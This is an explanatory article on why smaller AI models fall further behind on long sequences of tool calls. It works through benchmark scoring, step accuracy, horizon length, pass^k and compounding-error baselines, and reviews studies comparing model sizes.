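# Why smaller AI models fall further behind on sequences of tool calls than on single calls

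## Single calls, tool sequences and model size

A large language model generates text, so it depends on other software to look up a flight, change a customer's record or send a message. It usually reaches that software through a tool call, a structured request that names an outside function to run and supplies its arguments. A model that pursues a goal through such calls is an agent. Some tasks need only one correct call, while others need a tool sequence, a series of calls in which later ones depend on the results of earlier ones.

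Model size often matters little on single calls. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on six collections of function-calling problems, and the larger models did not consistently beat the smaller ones. Longer tasks are harder for every model. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers and concluded that models have become good at picking a tool for a single request, but that a model that can do each part of a task does not reliably finish the whole task. Their review covers agents in general, while Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of size in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models of 4 to 32 billion parameters a long series of simple additions. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but the larger models kept the sum right for many more steps.

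### One call

One airline booking can carry most of the vocabulary. It comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. A traveller, Mia Li, wants to fly from New York to Seattle on May 20. Before the conversation starts, the developer gives the model a schema for each available function, which states the function's name, its purpose, and its parameters with their types. The function that finds direct flights takes an origin, a destination and a date. The model replies with this call:

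`search_direct_flight(origin="JFK", destination="SEA", date="2024-05-20")`

After the model writes the call, the harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, step limits and parsing, finds the call in the output, runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. NVIDIA's documentation page *Tool calling* lists presenting the tools and parsing the response among the steps that distinguish tool-calling tasks from ordinary text generation. In Mia Li's case, the result lists two flights, one at 1:00 for $100 in economy and one at 6:00 for $121.

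A single-call task ends at this point and can be scored without a working airline system. Patil, Mao and colleagues, in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe a public ranking that covers thousands of functions because it checks the structure of a call without running the function. A typical item, reproduced in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, asks a question about a game, and the model passes if it calls `calc_binomial_probability` with the right parameters. The checker turns the call into an abstract syntax tree, which *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) explains as a map of a program's structure that leaves out punctuation and spacing. It then compares the function name and the names, types and values of the arguments with a reference answer, which may list several accepted values. If the reference date is "2024-05-20", a search for May 21 fails, and so does a search for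 "May 20" unless the reference also accepts that form.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the leaderboard's checker rejected calls for listing items in a different order when order did not matter, omitting arguments whose default value was correct, or differing harmlessly in capitals or spacing. The effect was small on the leaderboard's own single-call problems, where GPT-5.3-chat scored 84.1% with the original checker and 86.7% with a corrected one. On a different collection, xLAM-60K, correcting the checker raised the score for the same outputs from 17.4% to 82.3%. Two models that format calls differently could show a large gap on a test like that even if they were equally good at choosing calls.

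### Four calls for one booking

Suppose Mia Li gives all her booking details in one message. She wants a one-way economy flight leaving no earlier than 11:00. She prefers a direct flight but will accept one stop, and she wants the cheapest option that fits. She has three bags, wants no insurance, and will pay with her larger travel certificate and put the rest on the card ending in 7447. The booking then takes four calls.

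| Call | What goes in | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| `get_user_details` | Her user ID | Date of birth, gold membership, ID codes for two certificates and two cards |
| `search_direct_flight` | Airports and date | Two flights, both before 11:00 |
| `search_onestop_flight` | The same airports and date | Four connections through Atlanta, two of them after 11:00, at 255 and 261 dollars |
| `book_reservation` | Flight numbers from the connecting search, payment codes and birth date from the profile | A reservation |

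Some calls depend more than others on what came before. Neither flight search uses anything from the profile, and the search for connections is necessary only because both direct flights leave too early. The booking call draws on nearly everything before it. It must name flights HAT136 and HAT039, charge 250 dollars to one certificate and the remaining 5 to the right card, and record no paid bags, which follows from her gold membership and a rule in the airline's policy. The cheapest connection in the results costs 204 dollars and leaves at 7:00. An agent that no longer takes the 11:00 limit into account by then will book it, and the call will still be well-formed.

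In Yao and colleagues' version, Mia Li gives her requirements gradually. A second language model plays her, with instructions to say only what the agent asks for. She mentions the 11:00 limit only after the agent has offered her the two early flights. She brings up payment last and asks to use both certificates. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and use her second choice. The agent makes the same four calls, but now during a conversation with seven messages from the user. Each exchange between the model and its user or environment is a turn, and one turn may contain several steps. The agent fetches her profile and searches for direct flights in a single turn, and it calls no tool in four others.

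A user can also change the request. If Mia Li moved her trip to May 21 just before paying, the agent would have to recognize that both flight searches were out of date but her profile was not. This difficulty does not come from the number of calls, and that distinction matters for working out what a long benchmark measures.

### How a sequence earns its score

Many different conversations can lead to the same correct booking, so checking runs against a fixed list of expected calls would fail some good ones. Yao and colleagues instead compare the database at the end of a run with the one that the correct booking produces. They wrote each user's instructions so that only one outcome is right. A run succeeds if the two databases are identical and the agent has told the user any facts the task requires. Searches don't change the database, so an agent can repeat them without penalty. *When Interfaces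 Speak* (2026) also requires an exact match of the final database state when scoring agents that build their own input forms.

The comparison is quick and objective, but it misses a lot. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent still gets a full score if it books without asking for the confirmation the airline's policy requires. In the run they print, the agent never asks Mia Li how many bags she has. It lists the three free bags her membership allows, and she agrees because she does have three.

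According to *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), the leaderboard's conversation tasks compare the state of the simulated services with a reference after every user turn. A model can therefore repair a failed call within the same turn, but not in a later one.

### Four measures

Step accuracy is the share of steps done correctly, whether or not the earlier steps were correct. Task success is the share of whole tasks that end in the required result. Suppose the agent fetches the profile, searches for direct flights, searches for connections on the wrong date, and then books the best connection it found. Three of the four steps were right given what came before them, so step accuracy is 75%. Task success is zero because the agent booked Mia Li's flight for the wrong day.

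Step accuracy is easy to define for a running sum, because each addition is right or wrong given the previous total. Grading a booking takes more judgement, because after a search on the wrong date, the best next step might well be to search again, and the grader has to decide whether carrying on with the existing results counts as correct.

Horizon length is the number of steps at which task success falls to a stated level, usually 50%. A four-call booking is too short to measure it for a model that usually succeeds, but an agent could be tested on booking the same trip for everyone in an office, one traveller at a time. If about half of the runs are still correct after 20 calls, the horizon length is about 20 steps, or five travellers. Sinha and colleagues count a run as a success only if every step is correct. Under a database comparison, an error that the agent repairs in time doesn't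 count as a failure, so the same agent will tend to have a longer horizon.

The remaining measure, pass^k, concerns repetition of the whole task. It is the chance that a model succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, and k has nothing to do with the number of steps. Yao and colleagues introduced it because an airline needs an agent that gets the same booking right every time, although the wording of the conversation varies from run to run. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

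$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks. Six successes in eight attempts at Mia Li's booking give 75% for k = 1, 54% for k = 2 and 21% for k = 4. The average separates agents that look alike on a single attempt. An agent that always completes half of the tasks and never completes the other half has a pass^k of 50% for every k. If another agent completes each task half of the time, it also scores 50% on one attempt, but only about 6% at k = 4.

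### What counts as size

People usually measure a model's size by counting its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many models use every parameter to produce each piece of text, but mixture-of-experts models use only some of them. Such a model has both a total parameter count, which determines how much the computer must store, and an active parameter count, which is the number used for each piece of text. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B is named for its two sizes, about 30 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active ones. It is larger than an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model by total count but smaller by active count, and it is not obvious which count should matter for long sequences of tool calls.

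Here, a small model is an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) with up to about 32 billion parameters. A frontier model is one of the strongest available at the date of a study. Its size is usually secret, and some companies have stopped publishing the figure, as The Decoder noted in *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Outsiders can estimate size from speed and price. Epoch AI did this in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, guessing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, has around 400 billion parameters, but it called its estimates for closed models "rather uncertain". Price is a weak guide because, although running costs rise with active parameters, profit margins differ widely between laboratories, as Thompson, who compiles such estimates, points out. Comparisons by size therefore have to be limited to models with published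 parameter counts.

Even when a model's size is published, it explains only part of the score, because a gap between a small model and a frontier model always reflects training, data and harness as well as size. Kovalenko and Redchych ran the leaderboard's conversation tasks on three open models of 8 billion parameters each. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, which its developers trained specifically for tool calls, completed 70.1% of the tasks, Qwen3-8B 41.4% and Granite-3.2-8B 6.4%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial model of undisclosed size, completed 64.9%, less than Llama-xLAM-2-8B. Claude leads 59.1% to 53.6% when runs also fail for wrongly repeating an action or for deleting, sending or paying for something without being asked. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored zero because the harness could not extract any calls from its output. Its score therefore reflects a mismatch between model and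 parser and doesn't show what a model of that size can do.

### Three claims that need different evidence

To say that small models fall further behind on tool sequences because they are small is to make three claims at once.

The gap in task success between smaller and larger models grows with the number of steps. Showing this requires testing the same models at several task lengths, with the same tools and scoring. Comparing a single-call test set with a conversation test does not isolate the effect of length, because Mia Li's booking also differs from a single flight search in having policy rules and a user who volunteers little information. Very long tasks understate the effect, because the gap narrows when both models fail almost everything, even though the small model has not improved.

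The gap between small and large models grows over a sequence of calls by more than repetition alone would cause. A model that errs slightly more often per step will finish far fewer long tasks, even if the fortieth call is no harder for it than the first. To detect any further effect, researchers have to measure accuracy at each step in the sequence. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and the gap between small and large models widened. Keeping a running sum is quite different from making a booking, though, and the same pattern might not hold with real tools.

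Testing whether model size causes the gap requires comparing models that differ in size and as little else as possible, or changing a small model's training while keeping its size fixed. If an 8-billion-parameter model keeps pace with larger ones after training on long sequences, its size was not holding it back. The result for Llama-xLAM-2-8B suggests this, but it comes from one benchmark, and the model's lead over Claude disappears under the stricter score.

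Much of the disagreement in the 2026 literature is about whether model size explains the growing gap, rather than whether the gap grows. By the end, readers should be able to estimate how far apart two models would be on a task of 20 or 50 calls if the gap came only from repeating single calls, and to recognise when a measured gap is larger. They should also be able to judge whether a published trend reflects model size or only the particular models studied.

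## Calculating the gap that repetition alone produces

To tell whether small models have extra trouble with long tool sequences, a researcher first needs to calculate how large a gap repetition alone would produce. The examples here use two imaginary models, one that does 99% of its steps correctly and one that does 95%.

### From step accuracy to task success

If a model does each step correctly with probability p, and a task of n steps succeeds only when every step is right, then

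$$\text{task success} = p^n$$

This constant-accuracy baseline assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened at the other steps, and that the model never repairs an error, so a single mistake fails the task. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions before using the baseline and adopt them only for illustration. For a model that can recover from errors, the formula must also include the probability of a repair.

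The formula requires only that each step succeed with probability p when all earlier steps were correct, which is a slightly weaker condition than full independence. Under this strict scoring, a task fails at the first error, so any later errors lower the model's step accuracy without changing its task success.

Proposition 1 in Sinha and colleagues' paper turns the formula around to give the horizon length. Setting p^H equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives

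$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

rounded up to a whole step. At s = 50%, the 99% model has a horizon of 69 steps and the 95% model one of about 13.5, or 14 after rounding.

When accuracy is high, ln p is very close to minus the error rate, so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate doubles the horizon. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% adds 69 steps, while one from 95% to 95.5% adds about a step and a half. Both are gains of half a percentage point on a single-call test. The "illusion" in the title of Sinha and colleagues' paper is that scores on short tasks can look almost flat while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly.

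### Where the gap peaks

| Steps | 99% model succeeds | 95% model succeeds | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 95.0% | 4.0 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 96.1% | 81.5% | 14.6 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 59.9% | 30.6 | 1.85 |
| 20 | 81.8% | 35.8% | 45.9 | 2.08 |
| 40 | 66.9% | 12.9% | 54.0 | 2.62 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 7.7% | 52.8 | 2.91 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0.6% | 36.0 | 4.57 |

(The gaps come from unrounded values.)

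Each extra step costs the 99% model 1% of its remaining successes and the 95% model 5% of its own. Early on the two have almost the same number of successes to lose, so the gap grows. Later the weaker model has so few left that 5% of them is less than 1% of the stronger model's, and the gap shrinks. It peaks where the two losses are equal. Writing q for the weaker model's accuracy and setting the derivative of pⁿ − qⁿ to zero gives

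$$n^* = \frac{\ln(\ln q / \ln p)}{\ln(p/q)}$$

For 99% and 95% this is 1.63 divided by 0.0412, or about 39.5 steps.

Where the gap peaks depends heavily on how good the models are. It peaks at about three steps for a pair at 80% and 60%, and near 400 steps for a pair at 99.9% and 99.5%, where a difference of 0.4 points on one step has grown to about 54 points. The height of the peak depends only on the ratio between the two horizons, which is about five both for this last pair and for the 99% and 95% models.

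*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a gap that rises and falls in this way. Nine models had to follow a hidden chain of nodes, using a tool call at each node to find the next. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B both succeeded every time on chains of two hops. The larger model led by 20 points at four hops and by 60 at eight, but at sixteen it failed every run and trailed the smaller one by 13 points. Under the baseline, a weaker model never overtakes a stronger one. However, the scores move in steps of about seven points, which suggests about 15 runs each, so the reversal could be chance. Someone who tested only two and sixteen hops would have concluded that size made no difference to this task.

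### Whether the gap widens depends on the scale

The last column of the table gives the same results in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On that scale the gap starts at 1.65 and keeps growing. It reaches 2.62 near the point where the gap in percentage points peaks, and eventually grows by about 0.04 per step.

The ratio between the two horizons doesn't depend on the chosen success rate, which cancels out. It equals ln q / ln p, which is 5.1 here, so the 99% model's horizon is 5.1 times as long whether the threshold is 50%, 80% or 90%. Dividing the logarithm of the 95% model's task success by the logarithm of the 99% model's at any single length gives the same figure, so there is no need to find the horizons first. The ratio of failure rates does change with length, falling from five at one step to 1.6 at a hundred steps.

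Percentage points suit someone choosing a model for tasks of a known length, because they show how many more tasks one model finishes than another. Out of a hundred forty-step tasks, the 99% model completes 54 more than the weaker one. Log-odds are useful for comparing scores close to 0% or 100%, where differences in points are necessarily small. But a log-odds gap grows under repetition alone, so its growth doesn't show that long tasks are especially hard for the weaker model. The ratio of horizons is the right scale for detecting that, because it stays constant under the baseline.

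In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), the gap between the highest and lowest scores among 19 models grew from 19.8 points on single tasks to 29.1 points on chains of 20 subtasks, but shrank in log-odds from 2.1 to 1.2. Repetition alone would have widened the log-odds gap, so these results give no sign of an extra penalty for weaker models. They are limited evidence for or against such a penalty, because the long chains cover only eleven simulated environments, the models' confidence intervals all overlap, and one low scorer, gpt-5.4-mini, accounts for more than half of the gap on single tasks.

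### Ord's half-life

Steps are easy to count in a running sum and much harder to count in ordinary work, where one call may look up a record and the next may rewrite a program. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, puts the length of the task in place of the number of steps. In Ord's model an agent has a constant hazard: given that it has not failed yet, it has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task. Its success rate then halves over every fixed stretch, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample does:

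$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Here t is the time a person would need for the task, rather than the time the agent takes, and T₅₀ is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half of the time. The formula is pⁿ with a continuous n. It gives the same answer whether you count an hour's work as one task, as six ten-minute tasks, or as one 20-minute task and forty one-minute tasks. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

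Ord compared this curve with agents' results on 170 software and reasoning tasks that the research organisation METR had timed people doing. It fitted about as well as METR's own curve, better for some agents and worse for others, although it has only one adjustable parameter and METR's has two. The half-life also predicts how the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. An agent's 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model tested, METR estimated the two horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 25%. Ord judged this close enough to the prediction, given the noise.

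Ord did not claim the hazard is exactly constant, had not formally tested the fit, and left open whether other kinds of task behave the same way. The fit is also only indirect evidence for the mechanism it suggests, in which long tasks consist of many subtasks and failing any of them fails the whole task. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* describes a model with no chain of subtasks that explains the data about as well. In that model, task length works like a chess opponent's rating, and the agent wins or loses against the task as a whole. In its simplest form, an agent with a 50% horizon of h succeeds on a task of length t with probability h/(h + t). The two imaginary models would then succeed on 41% and 12% of hundred-step tasks, instead of 37% and 0.6%, and the log-odds gap between them would be the same at every length. The 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, which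 matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly better than Ord's figure of a third.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. A new analysis of METR's results had fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra shape parameter. The hazard falls as the task goes on if this parameter is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, all of them significantly below 1, and the estimate for people was 0.37. Ord also warned against reading much into the ends of these curves. The Weibull curve and METR's own fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull estimate of the task length an agent can handle with 99% reliability is a twentieth of METR's.

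### Unequal tasks and unequal steps

A falling hazard is one way to get such a curve. Ord had described another in a footnote to the 2025 paper. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, each task can have a constant hazard while the average hazard seems to fall, because the hard tasks fail early and those that last longer are mostly easy.

Pooling easy and hard tasks can make the baseline much too low. Suppose the 95% model is 99% accurate per step on half of its tasks and 91% accurate on the other half, so its average at one step is still 95%. At forty steps it completes 67% of the easier tasks and 2% of the harder ones, an average of 35%, while the baseline for a uniform 95% is 13%. The gap to a model that is 99% accurate on everything is then 32 points instead of 54. A researcher who calculated the baseline from the average accuracy would conclude that the weaker model held up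 much better than expected on long tasks, and could miss a real deterioration hidden by the pooling.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem affects the METR results. A mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard can always produce a success curve of the kind METR fits, unless the curve falls too steeply. Tasks with rising hazards can produce the same curve. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that had changed Ord's mind. The rating model may not be a true alternative either, because if the hazard rates of different tasks follow an exponential distribution, the average success curve is exactly h/(h + t). So Ord's original idea could still be right for each individual task, but we cannot tell from the pooled curve.

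Pooling probably also explains why the success rates projected in Mittal's paper decline so slowly. Mittal reports a mean step accuracy of 0.61 and projects 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100. If every step had an accuracy of 0.61, success would be 2% at 8 steps and practically zero at 100. An average over models and tasks could decline this slowly if it includes some near-perfect combinations.

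Runs of the same task can differ as much as tasks do. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered. When errors are concentrated in a few bad runs, more of the other runs have no errors, which also raises task success above pⁿ for a given step accuracy.

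Differences between the steps inside a task have the opposite effect. Suppose that in every task one step in ten is hard, with 59% accuracy, and the rest are at 99%. The average is again 95%, but a forty-step task contains four hard steps, and the chance of completing every step correctly is 8% instead of 13%. This is because the product of unequal accuracies is smaller than the product of the same number of copies of their average. Steps in tool sequences often differ in difficulty. In Mia Li's flight booking, for example, the final call is much harder than the profile look-up.

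Success also falls below the baseline if a longer task makes the steps harder. Zhao tested this with chains of small calculations, each using the result of the one before. The 24-step version of a chain was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of runs that got the first 48 steps right was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task continued to 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for about half of the drop in gpt-oss-20b and most of it in Qwen3-8B. An agent with more records to search through may have a similar problem, although Zhao's tasks involved no tools.

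In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also had models work without tools. They asked leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to shift every letter in a string, add long numbers or multiply strings of quantum operators. In all 19 combinations of model and task for which they fitted curves, the success rate fell faster than any constant error rate allows. It stayed close to perfect on short inputs and then collapsed, at lengths that ranged from 7 to 344. A baseline calculated from the short inputs would have greatly overestimated success on longer ones in all 19 cases.

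### Calculating the excess

Independent compounding serves as a baseline, which Chen and colleagues call "a useful null model". The calculation starts with step accuracy, measured on steps whose history is correct, with the same tools, harness and scoring as the long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows one way to measure it. Its system splits the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into single moves and gives each to a separate agent. The correct input to every move is known in advance, so a random sample of moves is enough to estimate the error rate. That rate stayed very stable as the puzzle grew, which suggests that constant step accuracy can be a realistic assumption when no agent has to carry a long history.

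Averaging step accuracy over whole long runs is a mistake, because the average includes any decline during the run. In Mittal's longer runs, accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. A geometric curve, pⁿ, still fit best of the three candidates in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, so a good fit does not establish that p was constant.

The sample also has to be much larger than it would for a single-call test. A model that makes two errors in 200 calls scores 99%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be from 96.4% to 99.7%. Its baseline at forty steps could then be from 23% to 90%. With 10,000 calls and the same score, that range narrows to 61% to 72%.

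When calls differ in difficulty, the baseline should use a separate accuracy for each type of call. For Mia Li's booking, the baseline is the accuracy on profile look-ups, times the accuracy on each of the two flight searches, times the accuracy on bookings. Calculating this product for each task before averaging accounts for differences in difficulty between steps. It also accounts for differences between tasks, if the accuracies were measured on tasks of the same kind.

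This calculation requires an actual count of steps. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) compared ten models with a geometric baseline on tasks grouped by how long a person would need, treating the long tasks as about four times the length of the short ones. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks, which predicts 33% on the long ones, but it completed 22.2%. Khanal, Tao and Zhou concluded that reliability decays faster than the baseline predicts, but the same calculation puts eight of their ten models above the baseline. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, had a predicted score of 30% on the long tasks and scored 62.6%. The factor of four is also doubtful, because they say a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 calls, while a programming task of that length may need 15 to 25. They attribute the shortfalls to errors that persist once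 made, but when a task counts as a success only if every step is correct, errors clustered in this way raise the success rate above the baseline.

Comparing each model with its own baseline is also necessary, because the gap between models can mislead. Suppose the 99% and 95% models complete 55% and 1% of their forty-step tasks. The gap is 54 points, exactly what repetition predicts, but both models are 12 points below their baselines. Taking the fortieth root of each score gives per-step accuracies of 98.5% for the stronger model and 89.1% for the weaker. The stronger model's error rate has risen from 1% to 1.5%, and the weaker model's from 5% to 11%. Repetition alone would have left the ratio of their horizons at 5.1, but it is now 7.7. Only that increase needs further explanation. Model size is one possible cause, as are harder late steps and longer inputs.

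## Testing models on many identical steps

Long tasks usually contain harder steps as well as more steps. If an agent fails at the last call of Mia Li's booking, it may fail because that call draws on everything before it, not because the sequence is long. To test length alone, researchers repeat one easy step and vary only the number of repetitions. The step has to be easy enough for the smallest model in the comparison, and a program has to be able to check every answer.

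### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out), and their test requires only execution. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user gives one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. The model therefore needs no plan of its own and no knowledge from training. It calls no tools, but looking up a number and adding it resembles reading a tool's result and using it.

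The prompt printed in the paper includes the entries alarm = 88, coach = −31 and doubt = −64. The table below shows three turns with those words, and its last column assumes that the model makes a mistake on the second turn.

| Turn | Word | Calculation | Correct reply | Replies with a slip at turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 0 + 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | 88 − 31 | 57 | 67 |
| 3 | doubt | 57 − 64 | −7 | 3 |

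In the last column, the third reply gives the wrong total, but the step is correct because 67 minus 64 is 3. Step accuracy for this run is two out of three, while task success is zero from the second turn on. Sinha and colleagues chose a wide range of numbers to make it unlikely that a later error would cancel the first.

The experiment tested Qwen3 at 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each model did the same 100 runs, and each run assigned new numbers to the words. The models had to answer immediately, without thinking (generating text to reason first). Thinking lengthens horizons a great deal.

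### Longer horizons for larger models

Horizon length rose with size in both families, even though all but the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first turn. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, but Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law to at most four sizes per family. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task success within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would still have 86% task success at turn 15 and would not fall to 50% until turn 69. A constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce Qwen3-32B's result.

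Models that are all nearly perfect on the first turn may still differ in accuracy. With 100 runs, it is hard to tell an accuracy of 97% from one of 99.9%, yet 97% gives a horizon of 23 turns and 99.9% gives one of 693. Some of the differences in horizon length could therefore be due to repetition compounding first-turn differences that were too small to detect.

It can't explain everything, because accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, and it fell more for small models than for large ones. Part of the fall comes from self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its own earlier errors are in its context. But average turn accuracy includes runs that had already failed, so its fall overstates how much the extra errors shortened the horizons.

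Sinha and colleagues also tested each part of the step separately. Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers but still had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly, though it stayed well above their accuracy on the full task. The difficulty comes from keeping the total up to date, and it increases when the model also has to look up words.

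### Steps that look identical but get harder

A long transcript can make the same instruction harder to follow. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, isolated this effect by giving Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message, and scoring each part of every reply. The model had to number each record, copy its code and add two integers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

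The record number was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and a repeat on a second computer also produced no errors. This is compatible with the running-sum result, because keeping a counter only requires adding one to the number in the previous reply. Errors in copying and adding stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step, but errors in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

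The model made more errors late in the run mostly because the late steps were harder. When a code came back after 5 or 40 records, the model missed it no more often late in the run than early. The extra errors came from codes last seen 150 or 300 records earlier, which could only occur later in the run, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as duplicates. It made this second mistake once before step 200 and 39 times after, when it had many more codes to confuse with one another. An agent that checks whether it has already contacted a customer would also have to search a growing list.

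Serval also points out that a falling curve of error-free runs doesn't show whether errors are becoming more frequent, since a constant error rate also produces a falling curve. Finding out requires calculating the hazard, which here is the error rate at each stage among runs that have not yet made that kind of error. After step 173, the hazard for duplicate recognition was 1.3% for Qwen3-8B, 0.16% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.046% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The drop from 8 to 14 billion parameters is clear, but the drop from 14 to 32 billion could be chance because it is based on five errors against two.

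Larger models were not more reliable in every respect. The 32-billion-parameter model lost count of the records in two of its 20 runs, while the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models never did. Five of the 32-billion-parameter model's runs had an error within the first 25 steps, and six had none in all 400. Only two of the 8-billion-parameter model's runs fell into either group. If this difference holds up in a larger sample, an average step accuracy would describe few of the larger model's runs well. However, the difference is significant only under the more lenient of Serval's two corrections for multiple tests.

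The kind of step can matter more than the choice of model. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five older models carry out between 5 and 50 operations in a single reply, and fitted a geometric curve to the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fitted accuracy per step was 98.7% when it updated seven variables, 92.9% when it rearranged a small grid, and 86.3% when it tracked alliances among ten agents. At those rates, its chance of completing the whole sequence correctly falls to 50% after about 53, 9 and 5 steps. The grid estimate is generous, since the curve gives 48% success at ten steps and Claude achieved 25%.

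Chapra and colleagues conclude that parameter count predicts performance poorly, because Llama-3.3-70B did worse than Claude on all three tasks. Claude's size is not public, so this comparison can't show whether size affects performance.

### Following a hidden chain by tool calls

Mittal's study is closer to real tool use and covers 10,664 runs by six open models, with 1.2 to 671 billion parameters, and three commercial models. In three of its four tasks, the model receives a series of instructions to update account balances, track a variable through reassignments, or edit a short string. As the series got longer, every model's success fell fastest on the string edits, while the strongest models' success fell slowest on variable tracking.

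In the fourth task, the hidden chain, each tool call reveals only the next node, so the agent can't plan its route. The table gives the share of runs that reached the right node.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
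| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

Among the open models, the gap between small and large is widest in the middle of the table. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models match the three largest at two steps. At eight steps they succeed in 7% to 13% of runs, against 67% to 87% for the three largest. At sixteen steps the gap narrows because every model succeeds in 33% of runs or fewer.

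Each column doubles the number of steps, so under the constant-accuracy baseline each score should be roughly the square of the one to its left. Several models fall much faster than that. Qwen2.5-72B scored 87% at eight steps, so it should have scored about 75% at sixteen, but it scored 13%. Qwen2.5-7B drops from 100% at two steps to 7% at four. If each score comes from about 15 runs, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but even at that rate the expected score at four steps would be 61%. Repetition alone can't account for such a drop. The individual inspections may not have become harder, though, because the agent also has to count its hops and stop at the right node, which is more difficult on a longer chain.

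Three models' scores rise at some point as steps are added, when they should fall. Llama-3.1-8B rises only slightly, from 7% at eight steps to 13% at sixteen, but Qwen2.5-7B rises from 7% at four steps to 33% at sixteen, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite from 20% at two to 53% at four. With so few runs per score, any of these rises could be chance, so small differences in the table mean little. The models are also old, so the table is better evidence of how scores decline as steps are added than of how many calls a current model can manage.

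Across the open models, the correlation between estimated step reliability and the logarithm of parameter count was only 0.36, which would mean that size accounts for about 13% of the variation in reliability. The correlation is not statistically significant, whether one counts six models or 24 combinations of model and task, and the models also differ in family, age and training. It therefore does not show whether size matters. The pattern at eight steps is better evidence that size does matter on this particular task.

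### The shape of the decline

A geometric curve fitted best in 28 of Mittal's 36 combinations of model and task, but most of the hidden-chain results fall more abruptly than a geometric curve would. In the other eight combinations, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped. These shapes are difficult to tell apart because each curve covers at most five lengths.

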